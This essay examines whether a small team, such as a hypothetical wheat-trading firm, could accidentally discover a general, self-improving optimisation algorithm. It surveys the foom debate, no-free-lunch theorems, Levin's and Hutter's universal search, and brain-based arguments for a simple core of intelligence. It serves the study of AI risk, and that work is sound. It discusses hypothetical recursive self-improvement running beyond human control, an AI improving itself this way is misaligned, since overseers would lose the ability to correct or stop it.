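# Could a general optimisation algorithm be found by accident, and how likely is it?

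## The argument for accidental discovery, and the reply from decades of failure

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a general optimisation algorithm, a single program that can solve new problems in most fields without anyone redesigning it for each one. Researchers have tried to build general AI on purpose since the 1950s, but these writers worry that somebody working on a practical problem might find such a program by luck, fail to recognise it, and apply it to its own code. Sceptics think this is extremely unlikely, because researchers who were looking for such a program went decades without finding one. Much of the material on both sides comes from blogs and forums of about 2008 to 2012.

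Suppose a six-person trading firm has a program that forecasts the price of wheat an hour ahead. The program tests candidate formulas, keeps the ones that would have made the most money on past prices, varies them, and repeats. This is slow, so one of the six rewrites the part that picks which candidates to test next. The forecasts improve a great deal. He notices that nothing in the new part is specific to wheat, and for fun he tries it on a delivery firm's routes, then a scheduling puzzle, then the layout of a computer chip. It beats the specialised software every time. On Friday evening he gives it its own source code, sets "run faster" as the goal, and leaves it running unattended.

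No such event is on record, but the setting, algorithmic trading, is an ordinary one. Quartz describes how Jim Simons, a former mathematics professor, took up predictive algorithms more than three decades ago; his firm, Renaissance Technologies, has made over $100 billion in trading profits since 1988. Trading gives a forecasting program quick feedback through profits and losses, and any gain in the program's speed or in the range of knowledge it can use can be profitable. There are also reasons to doubt that trading would produce a general algorithm. The fastest trading leaves a fraction of a second for computation, which limits how elaborate the program can be, and in slower trading the program competes with human professionals who are already hard to beat.

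### The terms

The trader's program is an *optimiser*, a procedure that searches a set of options for one that scores well on a stated measure, called its *objective*. Here the objective is the profit a formula would have made on past prices. A narrow system works in one field. A *general optimiser* efficiently solves new problems across most fields, without anyone redesigning it for each. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment procedure behind most modern machine learning, falls between the two. It is a *general-purpose method* that works on a huge range of problems, but people have to set up each one. Another such method would be valuable to a trading firm, but it would be much less than the story describes. A *self-improving optimiser* is a general optimiser that can work on its own design and gains enough from doing so to keep going.

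The trader has a *narrow goal*, a practical aim in one field with no thought of building general intelligence. He is also a *non-specialist*, someone outside the research groups trying to build general AI. His discovery is accidental in two ways, since he neither aimed at it nor understood it.

A *base rate* is how often an event happens among comparable cases. If 3 of 200 comparable firms made a breakthrough, the base rate is 1.5%. A *prior* probability is the chance someone gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the chance after seeing it. If someone thinks it 60% likely that her keys are in her desk, and searches half the drawers without finding them, half of the original 60 remains. That leaves 30 for the desk against 40 for everywhere else, so her estimate should fall to 30 out of 70, or about 43%. The fewer drawers she has searched, the less her estimate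 should fall.

### The argument in five steps

The steps below come from several writers, and the wording is a reconstruction.

1. A compact general optimiser exists, short enough for a small team to write.
2. People working on narrow goals can reach it.
3. Once somebody has it running, it would improve itself fast.
4. Many people do work of this kind.
5. So the chance that one of them sets off such a process in a given year is not negligible.

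Premise 1 depends on whether general intelligence takes a few insights or thousands, which people have long disputed. Premise 4 is a fact about employment that nobody contests.

One solid example supports Premise 2. Natural selection has no aim or understanding and favours only traits that help organisms reproduce, yet it produced human brains, which can handle wheat prices, chess and chip design. So a blind search on a narrow objective can arrive at general intelligence. But evolution needed an enormous number of organisms and a very long time, so it is a poor guide to what a small team can do in a few days.

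Premise 3 is the oldest part of the argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) traces it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then spot still further improvements. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". Der Spiegel (2026) describes the same mechanism in current terms, with a model programming a more powerful copy of itself, which then builds a still more powerful one, and so on. In Muehlhauser (2012), the process starts from human-level AI and leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. That is a demanding starting point for the trader's program, which would have to be good at designing AI in particular. Skill with delivery routes and chip layouts doesn't guarantee that.

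### Early history

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson is an economist, and Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to have a set of tools improve one another in secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He allowed that sets of tools do sometimes "stumble into" conditions that favour such mutual improvement. But he counted no more than three such bursts in all of history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, which gives a rough and low base rate.

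Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky instead emphasised how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

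Engelbart's case seems to count even more against the trader than against UberTool, because Engelbart knew what he was looking for. But people were the slow part of Engelbart's loop, and the trader's loop runs without people once he has gone home. How much the precedent counts depends on whether Yudkowsky was right about that difference.

Ben Goertzel came at the Institute's views from close by. He led OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI which the Institute had helped to fund in 2008, and he had held the title of Director of Research there. In late October 2010 Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, attacked the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably bring about the end of the human race. In the full text, which IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies)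 carried, he complained that he had found no clear written argument for this and had to construct one himself. He came up with four ingredients:

- a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans;
- human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them;
- a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves itself massively and beyond human control, is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level;
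- a hard takeoff from a design without proven safety would very probably end badly for humans.

He found the first reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. He objected more generally that pointing to a scary possibility "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

Goertzel had in mind people who build general AI on purpose, but his objection applies at least as strongly to the trader. The wheat story gives no reason to expect such an accident, even though nothing known rules it out. Goertzel also thought the path to a hard takeoff would be somewhat gradual, and that a takeoff was very unlikely before some system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. If he was right, somebody would notice the trader's system well before Friday evening.

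A few days later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, took Goertzel's line as its motto and asked the Institute (SIAI) to publish its probabilities and the reasoning behind them. One comment on the post gives a fairly close early statement of the accident story. The commenter wrote that AI researchers imagine an "AI-Manhattan Project" with resources to match the difficulty. The commenter's alternative was an "AI-Kitty Hawk", named after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, in which a few people in a basement are lucky enough to stumble on the last insight they need and have no resources to spare for safety.

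This differs somewhat from the wheat story, because the people in the basement are trying to build AI, just as the Wrights were trying to fly, and luck supplies only the final step. The comparison with the Wrights therefore supports the idea that a small team might build AI first much more than the idea that a team might build it without meaning to. Others in the thread disputed even that a small team might get there first. One objected that first prototypes usually accomplish little and need much more work, even in the case of machine tools and computers, which people do use to build the next generation. Another pointed out that the final Wright Flyer did not appear all at once, and doubted that an AI would, whether in a corporate laboratory or in somebody's home.

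In the same discussion, one side argued that programmers constantly write software that does things they never intended, so an AI that did the same could be a disaster. The other side answered that faulty software usually just fails to do its job. That reply is a problem for premise 2, because the trader needs a change that makes his program vastly more capable in fields he never had in mind, and most unplanned changes to a program make it worse.

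The Institute's own case never depended on accidental discovery. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised that case in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. His summary starts from some chance that a computer vastly more intelligent than humans will exist within 20 to 100 years. The later steps concern what goals such a machine would have and whether anyone could stop it, and they apply regardless of who builds it or why.

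### The reply from failure

The reply is that specialists with training, funding and the explicit aim of building general AI worked at it for decades without finding a compact general optimiser. Some worked directly on the property in premise 3, recursive self-improvement, which Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German AI researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel, has been studying for more than thirty years. An outsider who isn't looking for such an optimiser must have worse odds than these specialists had, so nobody should expect an outsider to find one by luck.

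A more recent essay, *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, lists specific attempts. People have trained neural networks to learn faster, let networks edit their own weights (the numbers that fix their behaviour), and built learned optimisers and set them to optimise themselves. They have also used program search to look for better optimisers and simulated evolution to look for better architectures. The trader's Friday experiment is fairly ordinary for a machine-learning researcher, and none of these attempts led to a runaway process. Companies have since succeeded in building much broader AI systems, but they did so through large, deliberate projects, so their success is not a precedent for the trader's accidental discovery.

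The weak point in the reply is the step from individual teams to groups. If an outside team has only a tenth of a specialist team's chance in any year, but there are twenty outside teams for every specialist one, the outsiders together are still about twice as likely to find the algorithm. The reply therefore holds only if a specialist team's advantage over an outside team is larger than the ratio of outside teams to specialist teams. Outsiders may also look in different places, though a trading team that uses the same textbooks and software libraries as everyone else probably doesn't look anywhere very different.

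The record of failure also bears on both premises, and people who cite it don't always say which they mean. The specialists may have failed because no compact algorithm exists, which counts against premise 1, or because one exists but is extremely hard to find, which counts against premise 2. How far decades of failure should lower the probability of either premise depends on how much of the space of possible algorithms the specialists had searched.

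### How the premises multiply

A March 2016 reply to Yudkowsky (Econlib, 2016) repeats Goertzel's complaint in a forecaster's terms. The writer argued that, taken literally, there is a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios in every scenario, and he wished for an unconditional probability with a time frame. We can calculate such a probability from the five steps if we put numbers on them.

Only premise 4 is independent of the others, since traders would tune their forecasts whether or not a compact general optimiser exists. Premise 2 depends on premise 1, because nobody can find an optimiser that doesn't exist. Premise 3 concerns how the optimiser behaves once somebody has found it, so it depends on both. The probabilities to multiply are therefore the chance of premise 1, the chance of a find given premise 1, and the chance of fast self-improvement given a find. Anyone who estimates premise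 3 without assuming the other two will tend to count the same doubt twice and produce too low an estimate.

Every number that follows is invented. Say there is a 20% chance that a compact general optimiser exists. If it does, say that each team doing narrow work has one chance in a million of hitting on it in a year, and that 10,000 teams do such work. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Finally, say there is a 30% chance that the optimiser, once running, improves itself fast. The yearly figure is

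0.2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0006

or roughly 1 in 1,700. This treats the teams as separate draws, and to the extent that they all try the same things the true figure is lower.

The total probability can never exceed 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, however long the teams search, because whether the optimiser exists and whether it would take off are single facts that do not change from year to year. Treating the years as separate draws as well would wrongly give about 26% over five centuries.

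One participant in the 2010 thread argued that even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive is morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain. Another replied that the same multiplication applies to the lives advanced AI might save. Neither calculation directly settles whether 1 in 1,700 is negligible, because that is the chance of finding a program that improves itself fast, and it would still have to be multiplied by the chance that such a program causes a catastrophe.

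Goertzel, who also joined the thread, predicted that any formal version of the Institute's argument would have premises so uncertain that the range on its conclusion would be very broad and would support neither alarm nor complacency. His prediction holds for the invented figures. Lowering each team's yearly chance from one in a million to one in a hundred million, a figure nobody in 2010 had the data to rule out, reduces the answer from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 170,000.

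## What counts as a general optimisation algorithm

The estimate of 1 in 1,700 started from a 20% chance that a compact general optimiser exists, but that chance depends on what counts as one. Under a loose definition it is 100%, because the mathematician Leonid Levin published a fully general optimiser in 1973 that fits on a page, though it is too slow to be useful. If the definition also requires good answers in a reasonable time, whether one exists is an open question.

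### Three grades of generality

General-purpose methods, general optimisers and self-improving optimisers differ mainly in how much work people have to do when the problem changes.

For each new problem, people using a *general-purpose method* have to decide how to represent the options, put the measure being optimised into a form the method can use, and tune the settings.

A *general optimiser* takes only a description of a problem, in almost any field, and returns an option about as good as specialised software or a skilled person would find, within a time the user can accept. This definition leaves open how many fields, how good an answer and how much time, so two people can disagree about whether a general optimiser exists just because they set these thresholds differently. In the wheat story, the standard is high for all three.

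A *self-improving optimiser* has to keep getting better by working on its own design, so a general optimiser that doubled its speed once and then improved no further would not qualify.

*How General is Your Algorithm?* (Kendall, 2009) gives a simple test for telling a general optimiser from a general-purpose method. The test is whether an algorithm that plans vehicle routes well can also draw up a staff roster without being changed. Kendall notes that even a small change to a single problem can make a good algorithm perform badly, so good performance in a different field is a lot to expect.

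Gradient descent fails this test because it needs a measure that changes smoothly as the program adjusts a set of numbers, and a roster has no such numbers until somebody builds a model that supplies them. Simulated annealing doesn't need the measure to change smoothly, but it fails too. It starts from one candidate, tries random changes, keeps every improvement, and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, though less often as the run goes on. A person has to write the possible changes for each kind of problem, such as swapping two stops on a route or two shifts in a roster.

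Integer-programming solvers come somewhat closer. The user writes the problem as a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some quantities must be whole numbers, so the same software can handle both routes and rosters. Many such solvers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, works out the best score each case could reach, and discards any case that cannot beat the best answer so far. These solvers are still general-purpose methods, although translating a problem into this form takes skill, many problems don't translate well, and the running time can grow very rapidly.

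A present-day language model is harder to place. A user can describe a delivery problem in ordinary English and then a hospital roster, and the same model will attempt both, often by writing a program or calling a solver, without a person translating the problem for it. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that a language model can in principle carry out any computable procedure, although the amount of computation required limits what users can get out of it in practice. I would put such a model at the second grade or just short of it, depending on how good its answers have to be and how much computation they can take.

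But it takes enormous amounts of data and computing to train, and six traders could not write one by hand, so it is not the kind of thing the wheat story describes.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

There is a well-known mathematical argument that a general optimiser cannot exist. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, so if one does better on some problems, it must do worse on the rest. They counted only how many different options an algorithm looks at, ignoring repeat looks and computing time.

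A small example shows why this is true. Suppose three options, A, B and C, each score either 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to assign the scores, and each is a separate problem. The aim is to find a 1 by checking as few options as possible. The table compares a search that checks the options in order with one that leaves B until last.

| Scores of A, B, C | Order A, B, C finds a 1 at | Order A, C, B finds a 1 at |
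|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | look 3 | look 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | look 2 | look 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | look 2 | look 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | look 1 | look 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | look 1 | look 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | look 1 | look 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | look 1 | look 1 |

Both searches find a 1 on the first look in four problems, on the second in two, and on the third in one. The remaining problem has no 1 to find. Any other search that never tries the same option twice has the same totals. Whichever option it tries first has a 1 in four of the eight problems, and whichever it tries next has a 1 in two of the remaining four. A cleverer search can't do better across the eight problems, because finding a 0 at one option gives no information about the others.

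The same holds for larger problems. Wolpert and Macready showed that, averaged over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that always climbs is no better at finding the highest point than one that always descends.

The weak point is the phrase "all possible". Suppose that in the real world the scores change at most once from A to B to C. This rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 and leaves six problems. The order A, B, C finds a 1 at the first look for three problems, at the second for one and at the third for one. The order A, C, B finds it at the first look for three and at the second for two, so it is never slower on these six problems and is faster on 0, 0, 1. It would be slower only on 0, 1, 0, which has been ruled out.

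Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, cite a proof by Igel and Toussaint that all searches tie only if any two problems with the same collection of scores are equally likely. In the small case, a lone 1 would have to be equally likely at A, B and C. Real problems rarely meet this condition. Two delivery routes that differ by one swapped stop usually have similar lengths, and randomly reshuffling the lengths among the routes would destroy that pattern.

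A general optimiser also needs the regularities in different fields to have something in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found some evidence that they do in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks as images, and fed them to neural networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no visual structure, the researchers could prove that the networks would predict new cases reasonably well. They explain this by arguing that real data tend to follow patterns that a short program can describe, and that neural networks are biased towards such patterns whatever the subject.

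This is evidence about prediction, and optimisation seems harder. Everitt and colleagues proved that some searches beat others if short programs generate the problems. But the advantage is limited, because some simple problems are still very hard to search. A combination lock with a million codes is easy to describe, yet any search that never repeats a code needs about 500,000 tries on average, since a wrong code gives no hint about the right one. A general optimiser would fail here too, which is why the definition says "most fields".

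Wolpert and Macready also objected that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to match the structure. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a toy model of evolution to show that learning from experience doesn't fully avoid this problem. Each creature in a huge population computes a fixed, randomly chosen function on the numbers 0 to 18, and dies if it gets the day's question wrong. After three days, all the survivors have answered three questions correctly, but only 1 in 19 of them answers a new question correctly, which is no better than chance.

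Real evolution did much better, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this is because simple mechanisms arise from molecules more often than complicated ones. So evolution had a useful bias from the start. The trader's program would need one too, although he might supply it without noticing, through the language he writes in or the formulas he chooses to vary. The theorems therefore do not refute premise 1, but they do rule out an optimiser that works equally well whatever the world is like.

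### Levin's universal search

Levin's algorithm applies whenever a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, as it can with "find a route shorter than 400 kilometres". The algorithm tries every possible program, giving shorter ones more time. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a version that works roughly as follows.

1. Choose a programming language in which every program is a string of bits and no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the shares of time in step 3 from adding up to more than the whole.
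2. Set a total time budget, starting very small.
3. Give every program a share of the budget that halves with each bit of its length. A program of 3 bits gets an eighth, and a program of 10 bits gets 1/1,024.
4. Check whatever the programs produce, and stop if an answer passes.
5. Otherwise double the budget and go back to step 3.

Suppose the best program for a problem is 10 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets enough time once the budget reaches 1,048,576 steps, because its share is then 1,024 steps. The earlier rounds took about another million steps in total, so the whole search takes at most about 2.1 million. In general, if the best program has *l* bits, the search takes about 2^*l* times that program's running time, to within a small factor.

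This procedure works for any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, not only for routes or chips. It is as fast as the best possible program for that problem, apart from a factor that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Nobody has to know anything about that program in advance.

That factor is too large for the search to be practical. If the best program has 100 bits, the factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. Even if the program finishes in a millionth of a second, the search could take about 40 million billion years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. A trillion computers would still need about 40,000 years. Yet 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's joke that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite", and 500 bits is only about 60 characters.

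The need for a quick check is a separate limitation, and it matters for the trader because his computer can measure a delivery route but cannot check a forecast until the hour has passed. Until then, it can only test forecasting programs against past prices, and a program that just stored those prices would score perfectly but be useless for forecasting new ones. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, distinguish problems with a checker, where enough time guarantees an answer, from problems of learning from data, where it doesn't. The wheat program starts on the second kind of problem and then shows its generality on the first.

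### P versus NP

Levin's search is also connected to the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Some problems in NP, such as deciding whether a salesman can visit a list of cities within a given distance, are *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would provide one for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

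Suppose they are wrong and P equals NP. Then some program finds the salesman's route in, say, *n*³ steps whenever one exists. That program has a fixed length *l*, so Levin's search finds a route in about 2^*l* times *n*³ steps, plus the checking. The factor 2^*l* doesn't depend on the number of cities, so the total is still polynomial. So if P equals NP, people have had an algorithm that finds solutions to NP-complete problems in polynomial time since 1973. (If no solution exists, the basic version runs for ever.) The algorithm would be useless in practice, because a program of 1,000 bits would make the constant about 10^301.

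Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov was unimpressed by the optimal search and thought it too abstract. Kolmogorov was much more interested in Levin's other observation, that all search problems reduce to a single one. The optimal search got into the 1973 paper only because Levin was in trouble with the Soviet authorities and friends urged him to publish everything while he still could.

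P versus NP matters less to the accident argument than people might expect. A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily give anyone a usable program. A proof that they differ would not rule out a general optimiser, because it would concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit. A delivery firm only needs good routes for the cities it serves. A polynomial-time method with small constants for an NP-complete problem would matter a great deal, since it would apply to routes, schedules, chip layouts and much else.

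### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to shrink the factor that multiplies the running time from 2^*l* to just 5. His algorithm also handles problems without a quick check, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, as long as someone can specify exactly what the right answer is. It runs three processes side by side:

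- one goes through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem correctly within a stated time limit, and it gets 10% of the computing time;
- another works out what those time limits come to for the case at hand, and also gets 10%;
- the last runs whichever program currently has the best limit, and gets the remaining 80%.

For any program *p* with such a proof, the total time is at most

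5 × (the time limit of *p*) + *d* × (the time needed to work out that limit) + *c*

where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on the size of the case. This looks almost too good to be true. If anyone could prove that a much faster way to multiply tables exists, Hutter's algorithm would already be within a factor of 5 of it on large enough tables.

The constants *c* and *d* make the algorithm slow. Before it can use a program it has to find the proof, and the number of possible proofs doubles with every bit of length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, Hutter's formula makes *c* more than 10^300 steps. The algorithm takes these steps only once per case, however large the case is, so in theory they become negligible, but in practice no case is ever large enough. Hutter acknowledged this, calling the bounds on his constants "tremendous". Schmidhuber thought both Hutter's algorithm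 and Levin's could be regarded as academic exercises.

### Why efficiency is the missing part

Levin's search is a short, fully general optimisation algorithm that a programmer could write in an afternoon. It is harmless because it is so slow. Given its own source code and the goal "run faster", it would still be working through very short programs after a weekend. Somebody might still find an efficient general optimiser by accident.

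The probabilities of the premises should be multiplied only if they all use the same definition of a general optimiser. If the definition includes Levin's search, premise 1 can be put at 100%, but premise 3 has to be close to zero because Levin's search would not improve itself in any useful amount of time. Premise 3 can have a substantial probability only if the definition is limited to efficient optimisers, and the 1973 result is then hardly any evidence for premise 1.

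Efficiency here has a fairly precise meaning, since each bit taken off the length of the best program halves the search. Achille and Soatto describe learning in these terms, as using past experience to make useful programs shorter. If a library of ready-made parts shortened a 100-bit program to 40 bits, the search time would fall from about 10^30 times the program's running time to about 10^12 times. A large computer could manage that for a quick program.

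Schmidhuber built a system on this principle in 2004. It spends part of its time on programs that reuse its earlier solutions. He first trained it on a simple pattern, a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about a third of a day on an ordinary PC. He then gave it the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Within a few more days it had found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks up to 30. Solving it with 30 disks takes more than a billion moves. Reusing what it had learned sped up the search about a thousandfold, but that is only about ten bits, and Schmidhuber had chosen a first task that helped with the second.

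*The program is still there* (2026) argues that when a search learns about a program only through its score, much as the trader's does, each bit of knowledge built into the search replaces at most one bit of searching. This counts against the idea of a small trick that makes search fast everywhere. It is a weaker objection to the trader's case than it seems, though, because he starts with existing tools. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was out of reach in 1960 and is easy to obtain now. A program that would have taken thousands of bits to write then may take a single short command today, so the chance of an accidental find probably rises as the available tools improve.

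Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He notes that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees" yet prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and concludes that people must have a quite efficient and universal way of guessing built in. But mathematicians also spend years learning what others have found, so we can't infer from their success how short an efficient program could be. Levin says it is still an open question whether a search algorithm exists that nobody could speed up even tenfold.

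## Whether a short general optimiser exists to be found

Levin's search is short but far too slow for premise 1, which requires a program that is both short and fast. People who think such a program exists often speak of a *simple core* of intelligence, a short set of principles from which general intelligence would follow. The human brain is the only example of general intelligence that everybody accepts, so most of the argument is about how much machinery a brain needs.

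### One learning algorithm in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a detailed recent case for a simple core in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks today's language models lack this core and that companies make up for it with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, and Byrnes thinks the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. If so, the areas that handle sight and speech differ mainly in what they have learned.

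He also points to how much this one design can do. Human brains have barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, yet people have since invented farming, science, computers and rockets. Someone operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours, without anyone redesigning her brain. That adaptability is close to the definition of a general optimiser. People also do more than copy what others already know. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having grown up with a grammatical language.

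Nobody can write this algorithm down yet. Byrnes says there are dozens of theories of what the layers do, all of which disagree, and that the simulations based on them are toys. He concludes that a big discovery remains to be made. But this also means that nobody has checked how simple the algorithm is, so its length is hard to judge.

### What the genome allows

Byrnes has a fallback for readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform. Whatever the brain's algorithm is, the instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, along with those for the rest of the body. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the total is

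3,000,000,000 × 2 = 6,000,000,000 bits

or 750 megabytes.

The genome's 750 megabytes is tiny compared with a finished brain. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, puts the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, at a hundred trillion. Even one bit per synapse would come to about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. So genes can't specify a brain connection by connection. They have to supply rules that apply repeatedly, and experience has to settle most of the rest. That fits Byrnes's picture of a repeated unit that learns, but it fits a brain with several hundred kinds of unit just as well, because 750 megabytes could easily hold a few hundred designs.

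At 40 characters a line, the genome's 750 megabytes would be about 19 million lines of code, a huge program for six people to write. If only 1% of the genome describes how the brain learns (nobody knows the real share), that part would be about 190,000 lines, which a small team could write over some years if it already knew what to write. Finding such a text by blind trial would be much harder, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible texts, and even a thousandth of that 1% is 60,000 bits.

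Bits of DNA also don't convert neatly into bits of code. Chemistry folds a protein into its working shape without separate instructions in the genome, for example, and a programmer would have to write out whatever part of that matters for intelligence. On the other hand, much of the genome has nothing to do with learning, and evolution was under little pressure to keep it short. The bound is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a description as big as a brain, but much weaker evidence that the description is short enough for a trading firm to find.

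### The case for many parts

Byrnes names Yudkowsky as the leading advocate of the scenario in which a small team suddenly builds a superhuman AI on very little hardware. But in 2002, Yudkowsky's view of the brain was very different from Byrnes's. He wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", and he compared its parts to organs. Losing the heart stops the whole body rather than making it slightly less efficient, and he thought a mind depended on its subsystems in much the same way.

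Yudkowsky described the cortex as 52 anatomically distinct areas on each side, while Byrnes describes it as one sheet of repeating units. Both descriptions can be true of the same tissue. The main question is whether the areas differ because genes build them differently or because they have had different things to learn. One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how hard it is to tell. Researchers usually assign face recognition to a particular patch of cortex, which looks like a part specialised for social life. But he cites a suggestion, based on which abilities are lost together after brain damage, that the same patch handles very fine visual expertise of any kind.

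Yudkowsky also quotes Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who wrote in 1992 that evolution has no special tendency to build organisms on principles that are "simple and general". They compared studying organisms to reverse engineering, which may reveal many very different components. On this view, a mind is a collection of specialised programs.

If they are right that the brain is made of many specialised parts, Byrnes can't use it as proof that a simple core is possible. One could still exist, because evolution can produce a complicated solution to a problem that also has a simple one.

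Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's early disappointment on "physics envy", the hope that one principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain much of physics. He thought the field's standard tools had become standard partly because a programmer could build them without a large store of existing parts. Neural networks and simulated evolution will work on any problem where small improvements lead gradually towards a solution, but he warned that "Genericity is not the same as generality." These are the general-purpose methods the trader has to work with.

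Even if Hanson was right that general intelligence takes thousands of small insights, the chance of an accidental find depends less on the total than on how many are still missing when the trader starts work. If he has a one in ten chance of supplying each missing insight by luck, and the insights are independent (both assumptions are invented), his chance of supplying them all is 10% when one is missing and 1 in 1,000 when three are. If general intelligence takes 1,000 insights and his software already contains 99% of them, ten are missing and his chance is 1 in 10 billion.

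The chance of an accidental discovery also depends on how the pieces combine. If each insight improves a program slightly, so does the last, and nobody gets a general optimiser overnight. If the pieces work only as a complete set, the last one could make an enormous difference, and somebody who already had the others might find it by luck. But that person would have needed a reason to collect the others. Yudkowsky expected designers to complete such sets by planning several parts together, which evolution can't do. A trader working on wheat prices could also plan ahead, but he has no reason to plan for general intelligence.

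### Short, but how cheap and how soon?

Byrnes's guesses about computing go well beyond the claim that a simple core exists. He thinks an AI based on it could learn from scratch to human level on something like one gaming graphics card. He also expresses this as a thousandth of the computing that companies were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. A gaming card doing 10^14 operations a second would need about six years for that, compared with more than 6,000 years for GPT-4's training. Ten data-centre chips doing 10^15 a second each would need a little over three weeks, and Byrnes expects researchers to use at least something like that. A trading firm could afford either the card or the chips.

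In the essay, he doesn't defend the gaming-card figure, which he says rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. People who disagree with those opinions have little reason to accept the figure.

He also guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and development to get from an AI that seems irrelevant to a superintelligence, meaning one that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. By contrast, he reads *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, as implying millions of person-years for the same gap. A six-person firm puts in 30 person-years every five years, so his guess seems to improve the trader's chances a lot.

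But it covers only the last stage, which starts when the new kind of AI first does something impressive. Byrnes thinks most of the work comes earlier, and that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without finishing. The trader would have to do that earlier work too. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who publish small experimental models and are deliberately looking for something better to replace language models.

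Byrnes explains the short last stretch by comparison with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch. He argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes very little more. A commenter on his essay disagrees, estimating that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. The commenter also notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range.

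The same commenter objects that even a simple core could take a long time to turn into a working system. The commenter says a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to the current models took many years of research. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm would presumably also be inefficient. The commenter therefore expects somebody with a big computing cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

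I find this objection persuasive for the trader, even if Byrnes is right about the brain. Language models show that a fairly short recipe can produce very broad abilities, but only with far more computing and data than a small team has. The wheat story requires the first working version of the algorithm to need little of either, and first versions are rarely that efficient.

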